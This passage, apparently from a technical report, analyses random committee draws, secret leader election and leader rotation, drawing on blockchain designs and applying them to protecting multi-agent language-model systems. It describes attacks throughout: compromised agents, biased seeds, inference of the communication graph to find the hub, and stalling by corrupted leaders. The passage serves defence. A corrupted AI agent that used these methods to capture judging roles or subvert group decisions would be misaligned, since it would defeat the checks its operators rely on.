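If the group drew one committee and kept it for all 20 decisions, the attacker would still control about 2.9 decisions on average, but it would control either all 20, with probability one seventh, or none. If a single bad decision is enough to cause disaster, the group may prefer to keep one committee, but only if the attacker cannot find out who is on it and compromise them.

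A majority vote of all seven agents needs four votes, so the two corrupted agents cannot win alone, but they can tip the result when honest agents make mistakes. Suppose the group answers yes-or-no questions, each honest agent is independently right 90% of the time, and corrupted agents always vote for the wrong answer.

| Agents drawn from the seven | Chance of a corrupted majority | Correct decisions |
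|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 74% |
| 5 | 0% | 85% |
| 7 | 0% | 92% |

Two corrupted agents also cannot win a majority on a committee of five, but the committee gives the right answer less often than the full group because it has fewer honest votes to outweigh theirs. If the group has underestimated the attacker and three agents are corrupted, they would hold a majority on the committee 29% of the time but never in a full vote.

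A random committee of three needs fewer than half as many votes as the full group of seven, and it is safer than a fixed committee of three, which an attacker can target and capture every time. But a group that can hold a vote of all seven should do so, unless most of its agents are corrupted. With four corrupted agents, the attacker wins every full vote but gets a majority on only 63% of random committees of three, though corruption that widespread is a bigger problem than how to choose the committee.

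A committee is more useful when a full vote would take a lot of resources. If 200 of 1,000 agents are corrupted, a random committee of 21 has a corrupted majority in fewer than one in a thousand draws, and it needs only about a fiftieth as many votes as a full vote.

### How large Algorand's committees are

Algorand is a blockchain that draws new committees for each attempt to agree on a block. Committee members learn privately that they have been drawn. *ALGORAND* (Chen and Micali, 2016) describes the original design, in which about 1,500 users do the work for each block. The paper puts the chance of a fork, in which the network splits over which history is correct, at less than one in a trillion, assuming that honest users hold at least two thirds of the money.

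The system in use has seven types of committee, which Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues describe in *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain*. The committees are designed to work when an attacker controls up to 20% of the stake, the money that users have committed to the system. On average, the committee that proposes blocks has 20 members, and the voting committees have between 500 and 6,000. Each voting committee needs a quorum of matching votes of 64% to 77% of its expected size. Algorand's published specification lists the same figures. Benhamouda and colleagues explain that smaller committees are more efficient but more likely to contain too many corrupted members. The designers therefore used larger committees where a contradictory decision would do the most damage.

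For example, the committee that certifies a block has 1,500 members on average, and a block needs 1,112 votes. To certify two conflicting blocks, an attacker would need 2,224 votes. Honest members vote once, while corrupted members can vote for both blocks. If 20% of the members are corrupted, even a perfect split of the honest votes gives the attacker only about 1,200 votes from honest members and 600 from corrupted ones, which is more than 400 too few. The number of members varies from draw to draw, but by a rough calculation, the chance that a draw gives the attacker enough votes is less than one in 100 trillion per committee.

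Blocking a decision is much easier. If the corrupted members refuse to vote, only about 1,200 honest votes remain, not far above the 1,112 needed. By a similar calculation, there would be too few honest members about 0.5% of the time. This failure does little harm because the other committees can then start a new attempt with a new draw.

These calculations cover only the randomness of the draw. Benhamouda and colleagues also allow the attacker to corrupt members during the process and to control when messages arrive. They prove that the overall design is sound and show how to choose committee sizes for any desired level of security. But some of their bounds for the system in use are weak. For example, they could not prove a meaningful lower bound on the probability that the system keeps making progress when message delays are unlimited for an unknown period. The one-in-a-trillion figure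 for the original design is therefore not a guarantee for the system now in use.

### When one honest member is enough

A proposal for Ethereum, another blockchain, uses a committee of only 16 members. The committee can be this small because it needs only one honest member to do its job.

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a few specialized companies assemble most of these blocks, so they could censor transactions they dislike by leaving them out. *EIP-7805* (Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL). In each 12-second slot, the network selects 16 validators, and each publishes a list of pending transactions it has seen. Whoever builds the next block has to include every listed transaction. Other validators record the lists by a deadline and refuse to vote for a block that omits a listed transaction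 without a valid excuse.

An attacker who wants to keep a transaction off every list therefore needs all 16 seats. If a third of validators are corrupt, the chance of that is about

$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{16} \approx \frac{1}{43{,}000{,}000}$$

With a new committee every 12 seconds, this would happen about once in 16 years. If half the validators were corrupt, it would happen about every nine days. Even then, the attacker would delay the transaction by only one slot, unless it also got every seat on the next committee.

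These odds hold only if every honest member has seen the transaction and listed it. Each member's list is limited to 8 KiB, so a busy network may have more transactions than the lists can hold. A block can also leave out a listed transaction if the block is full or the transaction is no longer valid.

*Formalizing FOCIL in Lean 4* gives a computer-checked proof, for a simplified model of the system, that one honest committee member is enough. The proof assumes that more than two thirds of all validators are honest and that a block needs votes from more than two thirds to become part of the chain. Those two groups must overlap, so every accepted block has at least one honest voter, who would have rejected a block that broke the rule. The committee can tolerate 15 corrupt members out of 16 only because the rest of the network enforces its lists.

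If a member publishes two different lists, the network ignores both, including any transactions the member had listed correctly. A corrupt member can thus withdraw a transaction after appearing to support it, so the proof's guarantee also requires at least one member who lists the transaction and does not publish a second list. By mid-2026, developers had scheduled FOCIL for Hegotá, a planned Ethereum upgrade.

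A threshold of one works here because members can only add to a block. A corrupt member can at worst fill its list with junk, and the size limit keeps that harm small. A team of language models could use the same rule for jobs such as flagging a suspicious message or adding an option for the others to consider. MAS-Shield, the auditing system described earlier, does something similar when one auditor's objection sends a message to a stronger panel. The rule would be dangerous for approving a payment, because any corrupted member could approve it alone.

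### Stake as protection against fake identities

None of these calculations accounts for a Sybil attack, in which one attacker enters the lottery under many identities. Blockchains usually counter this by making each member's chance of selection proportional to its stake, the money it has deposited and may lose. An attacker who splits a deposit among a hundred identities then has the same total chance of winning any one draw as with a single identity.

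*Accord* (Schuh, 2026) describes a system on the Solana blockchain that uses juries drawn by lot to settle disputes that software cannot, such as whether a freelancer delivered what a client paid for. Jurors deposit money in a pool, and the system draws three of them with odds proportional to their deposits. Each drawn juror has one vote, however large the deposit. A juror who votes against the final ruling loses part of the deposit, and the jurors who voted for it share that money and the fees.

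Anyone unhappy with a ruling can pay to appeal to a larger jury of seven, then 15, then 31. Schuh calculates that an attacker holding 40% of the deposits gets a majority on 35% of three-member juries but only 13% of 31-member juries. If the attacker holds 60%, its chance of a majority rises from 65% with three members to 87% with 31. An attacker with most of the deposits therefore benefits from appeals, and Schuh acknowledges that appeals cannot save a pool that an attacker has taken over.

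Even with stake, an attacker can have a reason to create extra identities. Accord gives each identity at most one seat on a jury, so an attacker with 40% of the deposits under a single identity could never get a majority. Splitting the money among many identities makes a majority possible, and Schuh's odds apply to this case. Each extra identity must make a minimum deposit, and a pool can also require a credential, for instance from a professional society or a service that checks that each applicant is a different person.

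An attacker could also bribe jurors after the draw. In Schuh's example, the dispute is over $2,000, each juror earns a fee of about $5, and a juror on the losing side forfeits 200 units of deposit, which can be dollars. By his formula, buying two of the first three jurors would cost at least $410. Buying a majority on each of the four juries would take 30 bribes and cost at least $6,150, more than the amount in dispute. The protection therefore depends on the victim continuing to appeal. An appeal to the largest jury requires $315 upfront, about half of it a refundable deposit. Schuh notes that an attacker could also pay the victim not to appeal.

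Letting everyone vote with their stake is not necessarily safer than drawing a jury. Schuh recounts that in March 2025 a single participant with about 25% of the voting power in UMA, a system that settles questions by token vote, changed the outcome of a $7 million betting market. A share that size can decide a question only if many other holders abstain or vote the same way. The advantage of a full vote in the seven-agent example also depends on all the agents voting.

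A lottery can use scarce resources other than money. Satija, Mehra and colleagues (2020) built *Blockene*, a blockchain that runs on smartphones and draws a committee of about 2,000 phones for each block. It allows one active identity per phone, certified by a secure chip inside, so an attacker needs another phone for each extra entry in the lottery. To save battery, Blockene reveals the committee a few minutes before it starts work, which gives an attacker more notice than Algorand does.

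A company that creates all its own agents does not need to weight the lottery by stake, because it knows how many agents there are and can give each agent one ticket. Stake becomes relevant when outsiders can add agents, as in an open marketplace. The agents' owners would then have to make the deposits, and the lottery would favor wealthy owners whether or not their agents were honest or good at the task.

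### What a small draw leaves out

A lottery ignores ability, so it may leave out the agents most likely to be right. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) develops this objection for online organizations whose members vote on decisions. It starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to questions with a right answer. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. Under these conditions, drawing a small committee makes the majority less reliable, because it discards what the excluded members know.

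How much accuracy a small committee loses depends on how accurate its members are. Schuh gives figures for independent jurors of equal accuracy. If each is right 55% of the time, a majority of three is right 57% of the time and a majority of 31 is right 71% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, three jurors already reach 97%, so a larger jury adds little. Extra votes also add less accuracy when agents run the same model and share its errors, although they can still make it harder for an attacker to win with a few corrupted agents.

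The loss is larger when one agent knows much more than the rest. Suppose a group of seven has one expert that is right 95% of the time and six other agents that are each right 60% of the time. A random committee of three leaves out the expert in four out of seven draws. If errors are independent, the committee is right 72% of the time, compared with 81% for a vote of all seven. Both do worse than the expert alone because the weaker agents can outvote it.

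Strnad adds that the people most worth having on a committee may be the least willing to serve if serving takes a lot of time. But he says a lottery can help when many poorly informed voters outvote a few good ones, because a small committee may happen to contain an unusually large share of the good ones. He notes that a group that serves only once is hard to target for bribery, unlike representatives with fixed terms.

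Strnad's main analysis assumes that all voters want the right answer, so it does not measure how much a lottery helps when some are corrupt. In the seven-agent example, if an attacker compromises the expert and makes it always vote for the wrong answer, a group that relies on the expert alone is wrong every time. A random committee of three is still right 52% of the time and a vote of all seven 54%, though both are now only slightly better than chance.

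## Keeping the draw secret and hard to manipulate

If one program draws the roles for a group of agents, the group has only replaced a central judge with a central assigner, which an attacker can also take over. Venice's lottery had the same weakness because it relied on one boy to draw the lots.

A program that only draws numbers is easier to protect than a language model because it reads no documents and follows no written instructions. A message that reaches a language model could influence its choice, so a group should not ask one to make the draw. But even a simple program holds every result in memory before anyone else sees it, so an attacker who can read that memory learns every assignment early.

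### A lottery without an assigner

Cryptographic sortition removes the assigner by letting each agent run its own part of the lottery and prove the result. Each agent holds a private key, and the whole group knows the matching public keys. The procedure has four steps.

1. The group obtains a seed, a public number that changes every round and that nobody could predict or choose.
2. Each agent feeds the seed and its private key into a verifiable random function (VRF). The output is a number between 1 and some large maximum, and it looks random to anyone without the key.
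3. The agent compares its number with a threshold. If a group of $N$ agents wants $k$ winners on average, agent $i$ wins a place when

$$\text{VRF}(\text{seed},\ \text{key}_i)\ \le\ \frac{k}{N}\times \text{maximum}$$

4. A winner does its job and attaches a proof to its message. With the winner's public key, the others check that the number is correct and below the threshold.

Each key gives only one valid output for each seed, so an agent cannot get a lower number by drawing again. The group also has to fix the list of public keys before the seed appears. Otherwise an attacker could generate keys until one won, and then register it.

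The number of winners varies from round to round. If six agents each win with probability one sixth, to give one judge on average, exactly one wins in 40% of rounds, nobody wins in 33%, and two or more win in 26%. Chen and Micali accept this in Algorand, where even the leader may not be sure that it is the leader. A proposal for Ethereum described on the ethereum.org page *Secret leader election* sets the threshold so that five validators win on average, which makes the chance of at least one winner 99.3%. One simple rule for choosing among several winners is to take the one with the lowest number.

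A small group could enter all its agents in the draw and make the one with the lowest number the judge. But if the agents compare numbers before the work starts, everyone learns who the judge is, including an attacker who is listening. To keep the judge secret, all six agents would have to judge the task and send their verdicts with their numbers, and the group would use only the verdict sent with the lowest number. This takes six times the work of a single judge.

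The software around each agent should hold that agent's key and keep it out of the prompt, because a model may repeat anything in its prompt. If a company keeps all the keys on one server, that server becomes a central target again, because an attacker who can read it can compute every draw as soon as the seed appears.

### Replacing members after they speak

Secrecy ends when a winner sends its first message, because its proof of winning identifies it. Chen and Micali assume an attacker who can corrupt any user instantly, so they treat every member that has sent a message as corrupted. Being identified does no harm when the job takes only one message. A leader that proposes a block has finished its work by the time the attacker learns who it is, and the attacker cannot recall the message.

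A committee that has to reach agreement is harder to protect because it needs several rounds of messages. An attacker who cannot corrupt a third of all users can still easily corrupt every member of a small committee after its first round. Algorand therefore draws a new committee for each step. Chen and Micali call such a protocol player-replaceable, meaning that it still works if entirely new members carry out each step. The members of one committee don't know who will be on the next and pass no private information to it.

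Some jobs in a group of language models could work this way. If a judge reads a shared transcript and casts a vote, a different agent can read the same transcript and cast the next one. A leader that keeps its plan in its own context is harder to replace, because its successor would not know the plan. To rotate leaders, the group would have to make each one write its plan into a shared record.

Algorand's defense also depends on how messages travel. Chen and Micali assume that every message from an honest user reaches 95% of the honest users within a known time. In *Secret Quorums*, Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi consider an attacker who controls the order of delivery. The attacker sees a vote before the honest members receive it, corrupts the sender at once and withdraws the undelivered copies. If the committee is small, the attacker can do this to enough members to stop a decision.

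On a worldwide network, that is a very powerful attacker. It is easier to imagine in a group of agents whose messages all pass through one router, if the attacker controls the router and can compromise agents within seconds. The attacker could also drop messages without compromising any agents, which would be more useful if it could tell which messages came from committee members.

### Proofs that hide the sender

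Perion and colleagues respond by keeping members anonymous even after they vote. Their design uses a ring VRF, which proves that someone on a list of candidates won a place without revealing who. Each candidate has only one output for a given request, so two proofs with the same output must come from the same member, and the group counts them once. An attacker who sees a complete set of valid votes still has to guess who cast them.

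This anonymity adds communication overhead because whoever requests a decision has to contact every candidate, including those that will not win. The losing candidates must send empty replies so that their silence does not identify them, and the network has to relay messages in a way that hides where they started. Perion and colleagues note that timing and traffic patterns can still reveal a sender even when the cryptography works perfectly.

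In a payment system that the same paper describes, the design's anonymous votes also replace a separate procedure for hiding who approved a payment. As a result, the number of messages needed to settle an account grows with the square of the number of validators instead of the cube.

Small groups get less from the scheme. Its committees vary in size, so the design aims for more members than it needs. Suppose a committee needs at least $k$ members and aims for $k/(1-\eta)$ on average, where $\eta$ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. Perion and colleagues show that the chance of falling short is at most

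$$e^{-\eta^2 k/(2(1-\eta))}$$

With a margin of 0.3 and a committee of at least 100, this is about 0.2%. Direct calculation shows that, with the same margin, a group of seven agents that needs three members would fall short in about 8.5% of draws. Anonymity is also weaker in such a group, because more than half of the seven agents would serve in an average draw, so an attacker who picked one at random would usually hit a member.

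Language-model agents are also harder to keep anonymous than validators. A validator's vote is a short, standard message, but an agent's argument may reveal its role, its instructions or the documents it has read. If the text is recognizable, attaching an anonymous proof does little to hide which agent wrote it. Anonymous committees of agents would therefore work best if members sent only a vote or a choice from a fixed list.

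### How attackers locate validators

Ethereum groups its 12-second slots into epochs of 32 and announces the proposer for every slot at least one epoch ahead, which gives an attacker about six minutes' notice. The schedule lists validators by their identifiers, so the attacker must also find the computer behind an identifier before flooding that computer with traffic.

Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024), in *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, found that locating validators took few resources. They ran four ordinary nodes for three days and only recorded the votes that other nodes forwarded to them. From patterns in this traffic, they located more than 15% of all validators. They reported the problem to the Ethereum Foundation, which paid them a reward.

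A proposer has about four seconds to publish its block, so a very short disruption can make it miss its turn. The next proposer would have a reason to cause one, because it could then collect fees from the transactions the missing block would have included. Heimbach and colleagues expect large operators to have good defenses, but argue that losing even one proposer in ten would delay and destabilize the chain.

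They also found more than 19,000 validators on a single node. Ethereum's lottery treats these as separate participants, but an attacker can disconnect them all at once. Similarly, if six agents ran on two servers, three on each, an attacker who took over one server would control half of the roles even if they were assigned at random.

*Evaluating Tor-based Location Privacy for Ethereum Validators* (2026) tested a way to hide validators' locations. Ten validators on a test network sent their votes and blocks through Tor, which relays traffic through several computers to hide its origin. This added 614 milliseconds of delay on average, or about 15% of the four seconds a proposer has. The experiment measured delay and performance, but the case for better security rested on theoretical analysis, so the paper does not show how many of these validators an attacker could still locate.

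### Secret leader election in Whisk

Another approach hides whose turn it is to lead and leaves the computers where they are. Algorand's method would do this, but it often produces several leaders or none, which complicates how Ethereum chooses between competing blocks. Whisk, listed as Ethereum Improvement Proposal 7441 (EIP-7441), is a design for secretly electing exactly one leader per slot.

Whisk works like shuffling sealed envelopes. Each validator picks a secret number $k$ and publishes a tracker, the pair $(rG,\ krG)$, where $G$ is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve and $r$ is a random number. Anyone can disguise the tracker by multiplying both parts by a new random number $z$, which gives $(zrG,\ zkrG)$. The second part is still $k$ times the first, so the owner can recognize its tracker, but nobody else can link the new pair to the old one.

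The network first draws 16,384 candidates in public. For the next 8,192 slots, or about 27 hours, every proposer disguises and shuffles some of the candidates' trackers and proves that it has not replaced any. A second public draw then assigns 8,192 of the shuffled trackers to future slots. A tracker's owner can see when its turn comes, and everyone else finds out when the block appears.

Half of the candidates never get a slot, so even when most of the chosen proposers have revealed themselves, the remaining ones can hide among 8,192 other validators. Large operators run many validators on one node, so the proposal estimates that these validators correspond to about 2,108 nodes, assuming a fifth of the nodes run four fifths of the validators.

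Secrecy also makes failures harder to trace. If a proposer misses its slot under Whisk, observers cannot tell which validator was responsible. A group of agents would likewise be unable to identify a secret judge that never delivered a verdict. Whisk also cannot stop a proposer from revealing itself early, for instance to a briber.

In *Secret Leader Election in Ethereum PoS*, Burianová, Perešíni and Homoliak (2025) simulated Whisk under attack and compared it with homomorphic sortition, which picks the leader by computing on encrypted data, so even the list of candidates reveals nothing. The simulated attacker could match 80% of validators to their computers, and 20% of validators had extra protection. The table shows the share of blocks that validators missed and the average time to process a block with 1,000 validators.

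| | Public schedule | Whisk | Homomorphic sortition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on each known proposer | 64% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Attack on many validators at once | 6–8% | 28% | 6–8% |
| Time to process a block | 13 ms | 265 ms | 34 minutes |

The 64% follows from the settings, since 80% of 80% is 64%. The second row is more surprising, because Whisk made the broad attack worse. Its first draw is public, so an attacker can target only the candidates. On the real network, with about a million validators, the 16,384 candidates are only 1.6% of the total. An attacker able to disable that many validators would stop about 1.6% of blocks by choosing at random, but every block by disabling all the candidates. Homomorphic sortition avoids this weakness, but it is far too slow for 12-second slots.

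These simulations were small, with 1,000 validators for Whisk and 100 for homomorphic sortition, and ran for six epochs without network delays. Burianová and colleagues ran the homomorphic version only once, and the 64% and 28% figures also come from single runs. The direction of the Whisk result is still convincing because it follows from the design. A group that announces a shortlist and then draws secretly from it protects its members only as well as a group the size of the shortlist would.

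The simulations also included an attacker trying to silence a chosen tenth of the validators. Under the public schedule, the attacker blocked about 70% of these victims, while only 6% to 7% of all slots went missing, which could pass for ordinary failures. Whisk prevented the attacker from timing its attacks to the victims' turns, but it hardly helped when the attacker kept all the victims offline continuously. Hiding roles protects agents from being targeted for the role they hold, but an attacker who wants to disable particular agents does not need to know their roles.

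*Secret leader election* describes both Whisk and its multi-leader alternative as research without a final specification. Ethereum has since made its proposer schedule more predictable rather than secret.

### Who can bias the seed

Anyone who can influence the seed of a secret draw may be able to bias the result. If a blockchain used its latest block as the seed, whoever built that block could change the seed by including a slightly different payment. Chen and Micali warn that an attacker with only a thousandth of the money could then ensure that every leader was corrupt. The attacker would need to try about a thousand versions of a block, on average, to find one that made its own user the next leader. Algorand therefore maintains a separate seed that such choices cannot affect.

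Ethereum's seed is called RANDAO. Each proposer signs the current epoch number, and the network mixes a hash of that signature into the seed. A proposer has only one valid signature per epoch, so it cannot choose what to contribute, but it can withhold its block, which leaves the seed unchanged. The seed at the end of an epoch determines who will propose blocks two epochs later.

If an attacker controls the last two slots of an epoch, it can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each choice gives a different seed, so the attacker can calculate all four schedules in advance and pick the best. An attacker that controls the last $k$ slots can choose from $2^k$ seeds. It loses the reward for each block it withholds.

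Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) computed the most an attacker could gain from this game. An attacker with 5% of the stake could propose 5.05% of blocks, one with 10% could propose 10.19%, and one with 20% could propose 20.68%. The gain is small because the attacker rarely controls the end of an epoch. For example, an attacker with 10% of the stake holds the last two slots in only 1% of epochs.

These figures are computed limits, and there is no sign that anyone has reached them. Alpturer and Weinberg looked at missed blocks over about 18 months and found no increase near the ends of epochs, where manipulation would cause one. They also cite work showing that lotteries like Algorand's can be manipulated slightly. A well-connected attacker with 10% of the stake could propose between 10.08% and 10.15% of the blocks.

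Counting blocks may understate the incentive to manipulate the draw, because some blocks are worth more than others. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) repeats the analysis for several kinds of reward. MEV is the profit a proposer can make by choosing and ordering transactions. In one model, five or more blocks in a row earn a large bonus, as they might for someone manipulating a price. An attacker with 20% of the stake gains 4.8% over honest behavior in this model, compared with 3.4% if all blocks are worth the same. An attacker with 30% gains more than 10%, compared with 4.8%.

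Rewards that carry over from a missed block to the next one also make manipulation more attractive, because the attacker loses less by withholding. Longer epochs reduce the gain from manipulation in every model that Alpturer and colleagues tried. They also designed a penalty that is largest for missing the last slots of an epoch and showed that it can make honest behavior nearly optimal. They kept their reward models simple on purpose, and they note that profits from runs of consecutive blocks are still uncommon on Ethereum.

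Small groups of agents are much easier to manipulate. Suppose six agents each contribute a random number to the seed that chooses the hub, and a compromised agent contributes last. If it can pick any number, it can make itself the hub every time. The group can prevent this by having every agent publish a fingerprint of its number before anyone reveals one. The compromised agent can then only reveal its number or refuse, but choosing between those two outcomes still raises its chance of becoming the hub from 17% to 31%.

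A lone attacker gains nothing by withholding its number if the group excludes any agent that does so from the role. Two compromised agents can still help each other. If both reveal last, one of them can get the role 80% of the time without the exclusion rule and 57% of the time with it, compared with 33% in a fair draw.

The person who requests a decision can also be a threat. In Secret Quorums, the requester supplies a random number that goes into the seed, so a dishonest requester can keep trying new numbers until the draw suits them. Perion and colleagues show that this takes an impractical number of attempts when committees are large. In the earlier example, with two corrupted agents out of seven, one in seven of the possible three-agent committees has a corrupted majority, so a dishonest requester would need about seven attempts.

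A group could take its seed from an outside service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. Alpturer and Weinberg point out that this concentrates trust in whoever runs the service. Using such a service may still be the better choice for a company with a few agents, as long as the company fixes the list of agents before the service publishes its number.

### Manipulating the pool

An attacker who can't influence the seed may still be able to influence who enters the lottery and what their odds are. Citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people drawn by lot to advise on policy, often have quotas for characteristics such as age, region or education. Volunteers usually report these characteristics themselves. Suppose an assembly reserves ten seats for each of two groups, and 100 volunteers come from the first group but only 20 from the second. A volunteer from the first group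 has a 10% chance of a seat, but could raise it to 48% by claiming to belong to the second.

Quotas for agents would create the same incentive. A group that wants to avoid shared weaknesses might reserve one committee seat for each type of model. If 18 agents run one model and two run another, an attacker who adds an agent to the pool would have a one in 19 chance of a seat by declaring the common model and a one in three chance by declaring the rare one. A quota based on what agents report about themselves could therefore make the committee less safe than a plain lottery, so the group should check which model each agent runs before relying on a quota.

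### Inferring which agents exchange messages

Even a random and secret draw fails if an attacker can work out the result from what the agents write. Agents that exchange messages tend to pick up each other's content, which leaves traces in their output. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* explains that a recovered communication graph shows which agents receive the most messages or lie on the most paths, and are therefore worth attacking. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWeaver*, found that controlling a single agent, even a non-central one, can be enough to infer the whole graph.

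The two published ways of hiding the graph differ in what they assume the attacker can see. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* proposes running the task on the real graph while showing outsiders a version of the agents' reasoning rewritten to fit a false graph. This requires the defender to control everything the attacker sees. *Illusion* assumes the attacker has obtained the agents' actual messages, for instance from a leaked memory, so it mixes fake messages in with the real ones.

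The tests of *Illusion* measure an attacker's success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of guessed links that exist with the share of existing links that were guessed. The defense lowered the score of the best inference method from more than 0.87 to 0.62. Attackers who first tried to filter out the fake messages scored even lower, at about 0.5, because they also removed many genuine ones. Three fake links used about 1,000 extra tokens, and three more used another 1,000 but added less protection. The agents' accuracy on their tasks stayed about the same in most settings, though the tests could not rule out a loss of more than five points on hard science questions when the agents were connected in a star.

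Fake links can lower an attacker's F1 score without hiding the hub. In a star of six agents, the hub has five links and each leaf has one. With three fake links added between leaves, no leaf has more than four. An attacker who accepted all eight links as real would have an F1 score of only 0.77 but would still identify the hub, because no other agent has as many links. For a group that wants to protect a central agent, the share of trials in which the attacker finds that agent would be a more useful measure.

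Frequent reshuffling might help where fake links do not, because it makes the inferred graph out of date. If an attacker needs the messages from a complete task to infer the graph, and the group draws new links before the next task, the attacker learns only which agent was the hub during the previous task.

This also may not work for long. An attacker may learn to recognize individual agents from how they write, and that knowledge stays useful after the links change. The attacker may also be able to identify a new hub from its first instruction to the others. If the group switches among only a few graphs, an attacker who has seen them all needs just enough messages to tell which one is in use.

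No published experiment appears to have tested reshuffling against an attacker who infers the graph. A direct test would vary how often the links change and record how often the attacker identifies the current hub in time to act on that information.

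## Rotating the leader or the judge

The identities of leaders, and of judges who score many answers in a row, are hard to keep secret, so groups usually rotate these roles openly. Open rotation does little against a fast adaptive attacker, but it can limit how long a bad leader delays the group and how much a biased judge distorts the group's scores.

### How agents agree under a leader

Leader-based agreement is older than language models. Engineers developed it so that servers holding copies of the same records would carry out the same commands in the same order, even if some servers were Byzantine. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes a version designed for frequent changes of leader. It keeps the classical requirement that fewer than one third of members be Byzantine, so a group of $n=7$ can tolerate $f=2$. The protocol runs in numbered views, each with a leader known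 to everyone. A view has five steps.

1. Members report the latest proposal that they know has enough support, and the leader makes a new proposal that builds on it.
2. Each member checks the proposal and sends the leader a signed vote.
3. Once the leader has votes from a quorum of $n-f$ members (five out of seven), it combines them into a certificate and sends this to everyone.
4. Two more rounds of voting confirm the certificate, and the decision becomes final.
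5. A member that waits too long at any point moves on to the next view, which has a different leader.

Any two quorums of five in a group of seven share at least three members, including at least one honest member. Honest members vote only once per round, so a bad leader cannot get two conflicting proposals approved in the same round. The leader can still stall the group, but changing leaders limits how long the delay lasts.

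*Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) explains that older protocols such as PBFT keep the same leader until it fails, while HotStuff changes leader for every decision. Replacing the leader each time limits the influence of one that does poor work without failing outright.

*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts this kind of protocol to language models in a system called Trusted MultiLLMN. The leader sends a user's question and its own answer to the other models (followers). Each follower writes its own answer and votes against the leader's if it rates its own higher. Each model's vote is weighted by how good and how trustworthy the model has been, and the leader's answer needs more than two thirds of the total weight. A second round of votes then confirms the result.

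*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes Trusted MultiLLMN as changing its leader every round, as HotStuff does. The original paper, by Luo and colleagues, is less clear about this. In its design, the model that receives the user's request becomes the leader and tries again after a timeout. The paper mentions re-election but doesn't specify a procedure. If users choose which model to contact, an attacker who controls one model leads every request that reaches it. The leader also sets the followers' voting weights, so a corrupted leader could favor its allies unless the followers check the weights.

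In simulations with ten models, Luo and colleagues found that their protocol had better "consensus security" than three other protocols. They measured this by how often a vote passed the threshold, so a vote that approved a corrupted leader's wrong answer would count as a success. The results show that the group reaches agreement more often, but not that it agrees on better answers when a leader is malicious.

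### A fixed cycle compared with a random draw

Suppose two agents in a group of seven are Byzantine and stall whenever they lead, while every honest leader succeeds. If leadership rotates in a fixed cycle, the group reaches an honest leader by the third turn at the latest. *OrbitBFT* (2026), a design for satellite networks, gives the general bound that a cycle reaches an honest leader within $f+1$ leader changes.

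If the group instead draws each leader at random from all seven agents, including those that have just failed, each draw gives an honest leader with probability 5/7. The average number of leaders it needs is

$$\frac{1}{5/7} = 1.4$$

There is no fixed limit on how many bad leaders can come in a row, because the chance that the first $k$ leaders are all bad is $(2/7)^k$, which never reaches zero. Luo and colleagues use the same formula to argue that Trusted MultiLLMN eventually succeeds. But the formula applies to a group that draws a new leader for each attempt. In the case they analyze, the same leader tries again, so a Byzantine leader could fail every time.

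In the long run, the fixed cycle also needs an average of 1.4 leaders per decision, since every seven turns produce five decisions. The two methods differ only in how the delays are spread out. The table shows the share of decisions that need each number of leaders. The last column covers a group that shuffles all seven agents into a new order for each decision.

| Leaders needed | Cycle, Byzantine agents adjacent | Cycle, Byzantine agents apart | Random draw | New random order |
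|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 6% | 5% |
| 4 or more | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Average | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.33 |

Long delays are rare under the random draw, but a group that makes many decisions should expect some. Over 100 decisions, there is a 91% chance that at least one needs four or more leaders. The delay can also grow faster than the number of failed leaders, because Yin and colleagues propose doubling the waiting time after each failure. If the first wait is one minute, two bad leaders in a row delay the decision by three minutes and four in a row delay it by 15. A new random order for each decision avoids this problem, since it never repeats a leader that has just failed.

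The cycle's limit of two bad leaders holds only against a static attacker. An adaptive attacker could disable each scheduled leader in turn, unless the group used secret leader election. A schedule can also give the role to an agent that isn't ready. *Optimizing View Change for Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Parallel Consensus* (2026) notes that the next server in line may be slow or lack the latest records, which is one argument for choosing leaders by past performance.

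A random draw can do better than a fixed cycle in chained HotStuff, a faster version in which each leader makes a new proposal while collecting votes on the previous one. A proposal becomes final only after several linked views succeed, which takes four honest leaders in a row if Byzantine leaders discard the votes they receive. If the cycle is two honest agents, a Byzantine one, three honest agents and another Byzantine one, it never has four honest leaders in a row, so the group never decides anything. A third of the possible placements of two Byzantine agents among seven have this flaw. A random draw eventually produces four honest leaders in a row, after about ten leaders on average. Giving each agent four consecutive turns would also solve the problem while keeping the cycle.

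### When honest leaders fail too

The figure of 1.4 leaders depends on every honest leader succeeding. That is a reasonable assumption for servers, which can check whether a command is valid, but language models may disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

Jo makes two objections to leader-based agreement among language models. The first is that several bad leaders in a row add a lot of delay, because each new attempt requires more calls to slow models. The second is that a quorum can accept a mediocre answer from an honest leader. In Jo's example, seven agents write answers of different quality, and the agent with the fourth-best answer leads. The three agents with worse answers vote for it, and the leader's own vote completes a majority of four.

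A quorum of five is stricter, but it would still accept the third-best answer. If all seven agents are honest and the leader is drawn at random until an answer passes, the group ends up with the best answer only one time in three.

Byzantine followers can make the strict quorum very slow. Suppose two of the seven agents vote against every honest leader. An honest leader's answer then needs all five honest agents' votes, and under Trusted MultiLLMN's voting rule each agent approves only if its own answer is no better than the leader's. With equal voting weights, only the honest agent with the best answer can succeed. Choosing leaders at random takes seven draws on average to reach that agent, instead of 1.4, and a cycle may take all seven turns.

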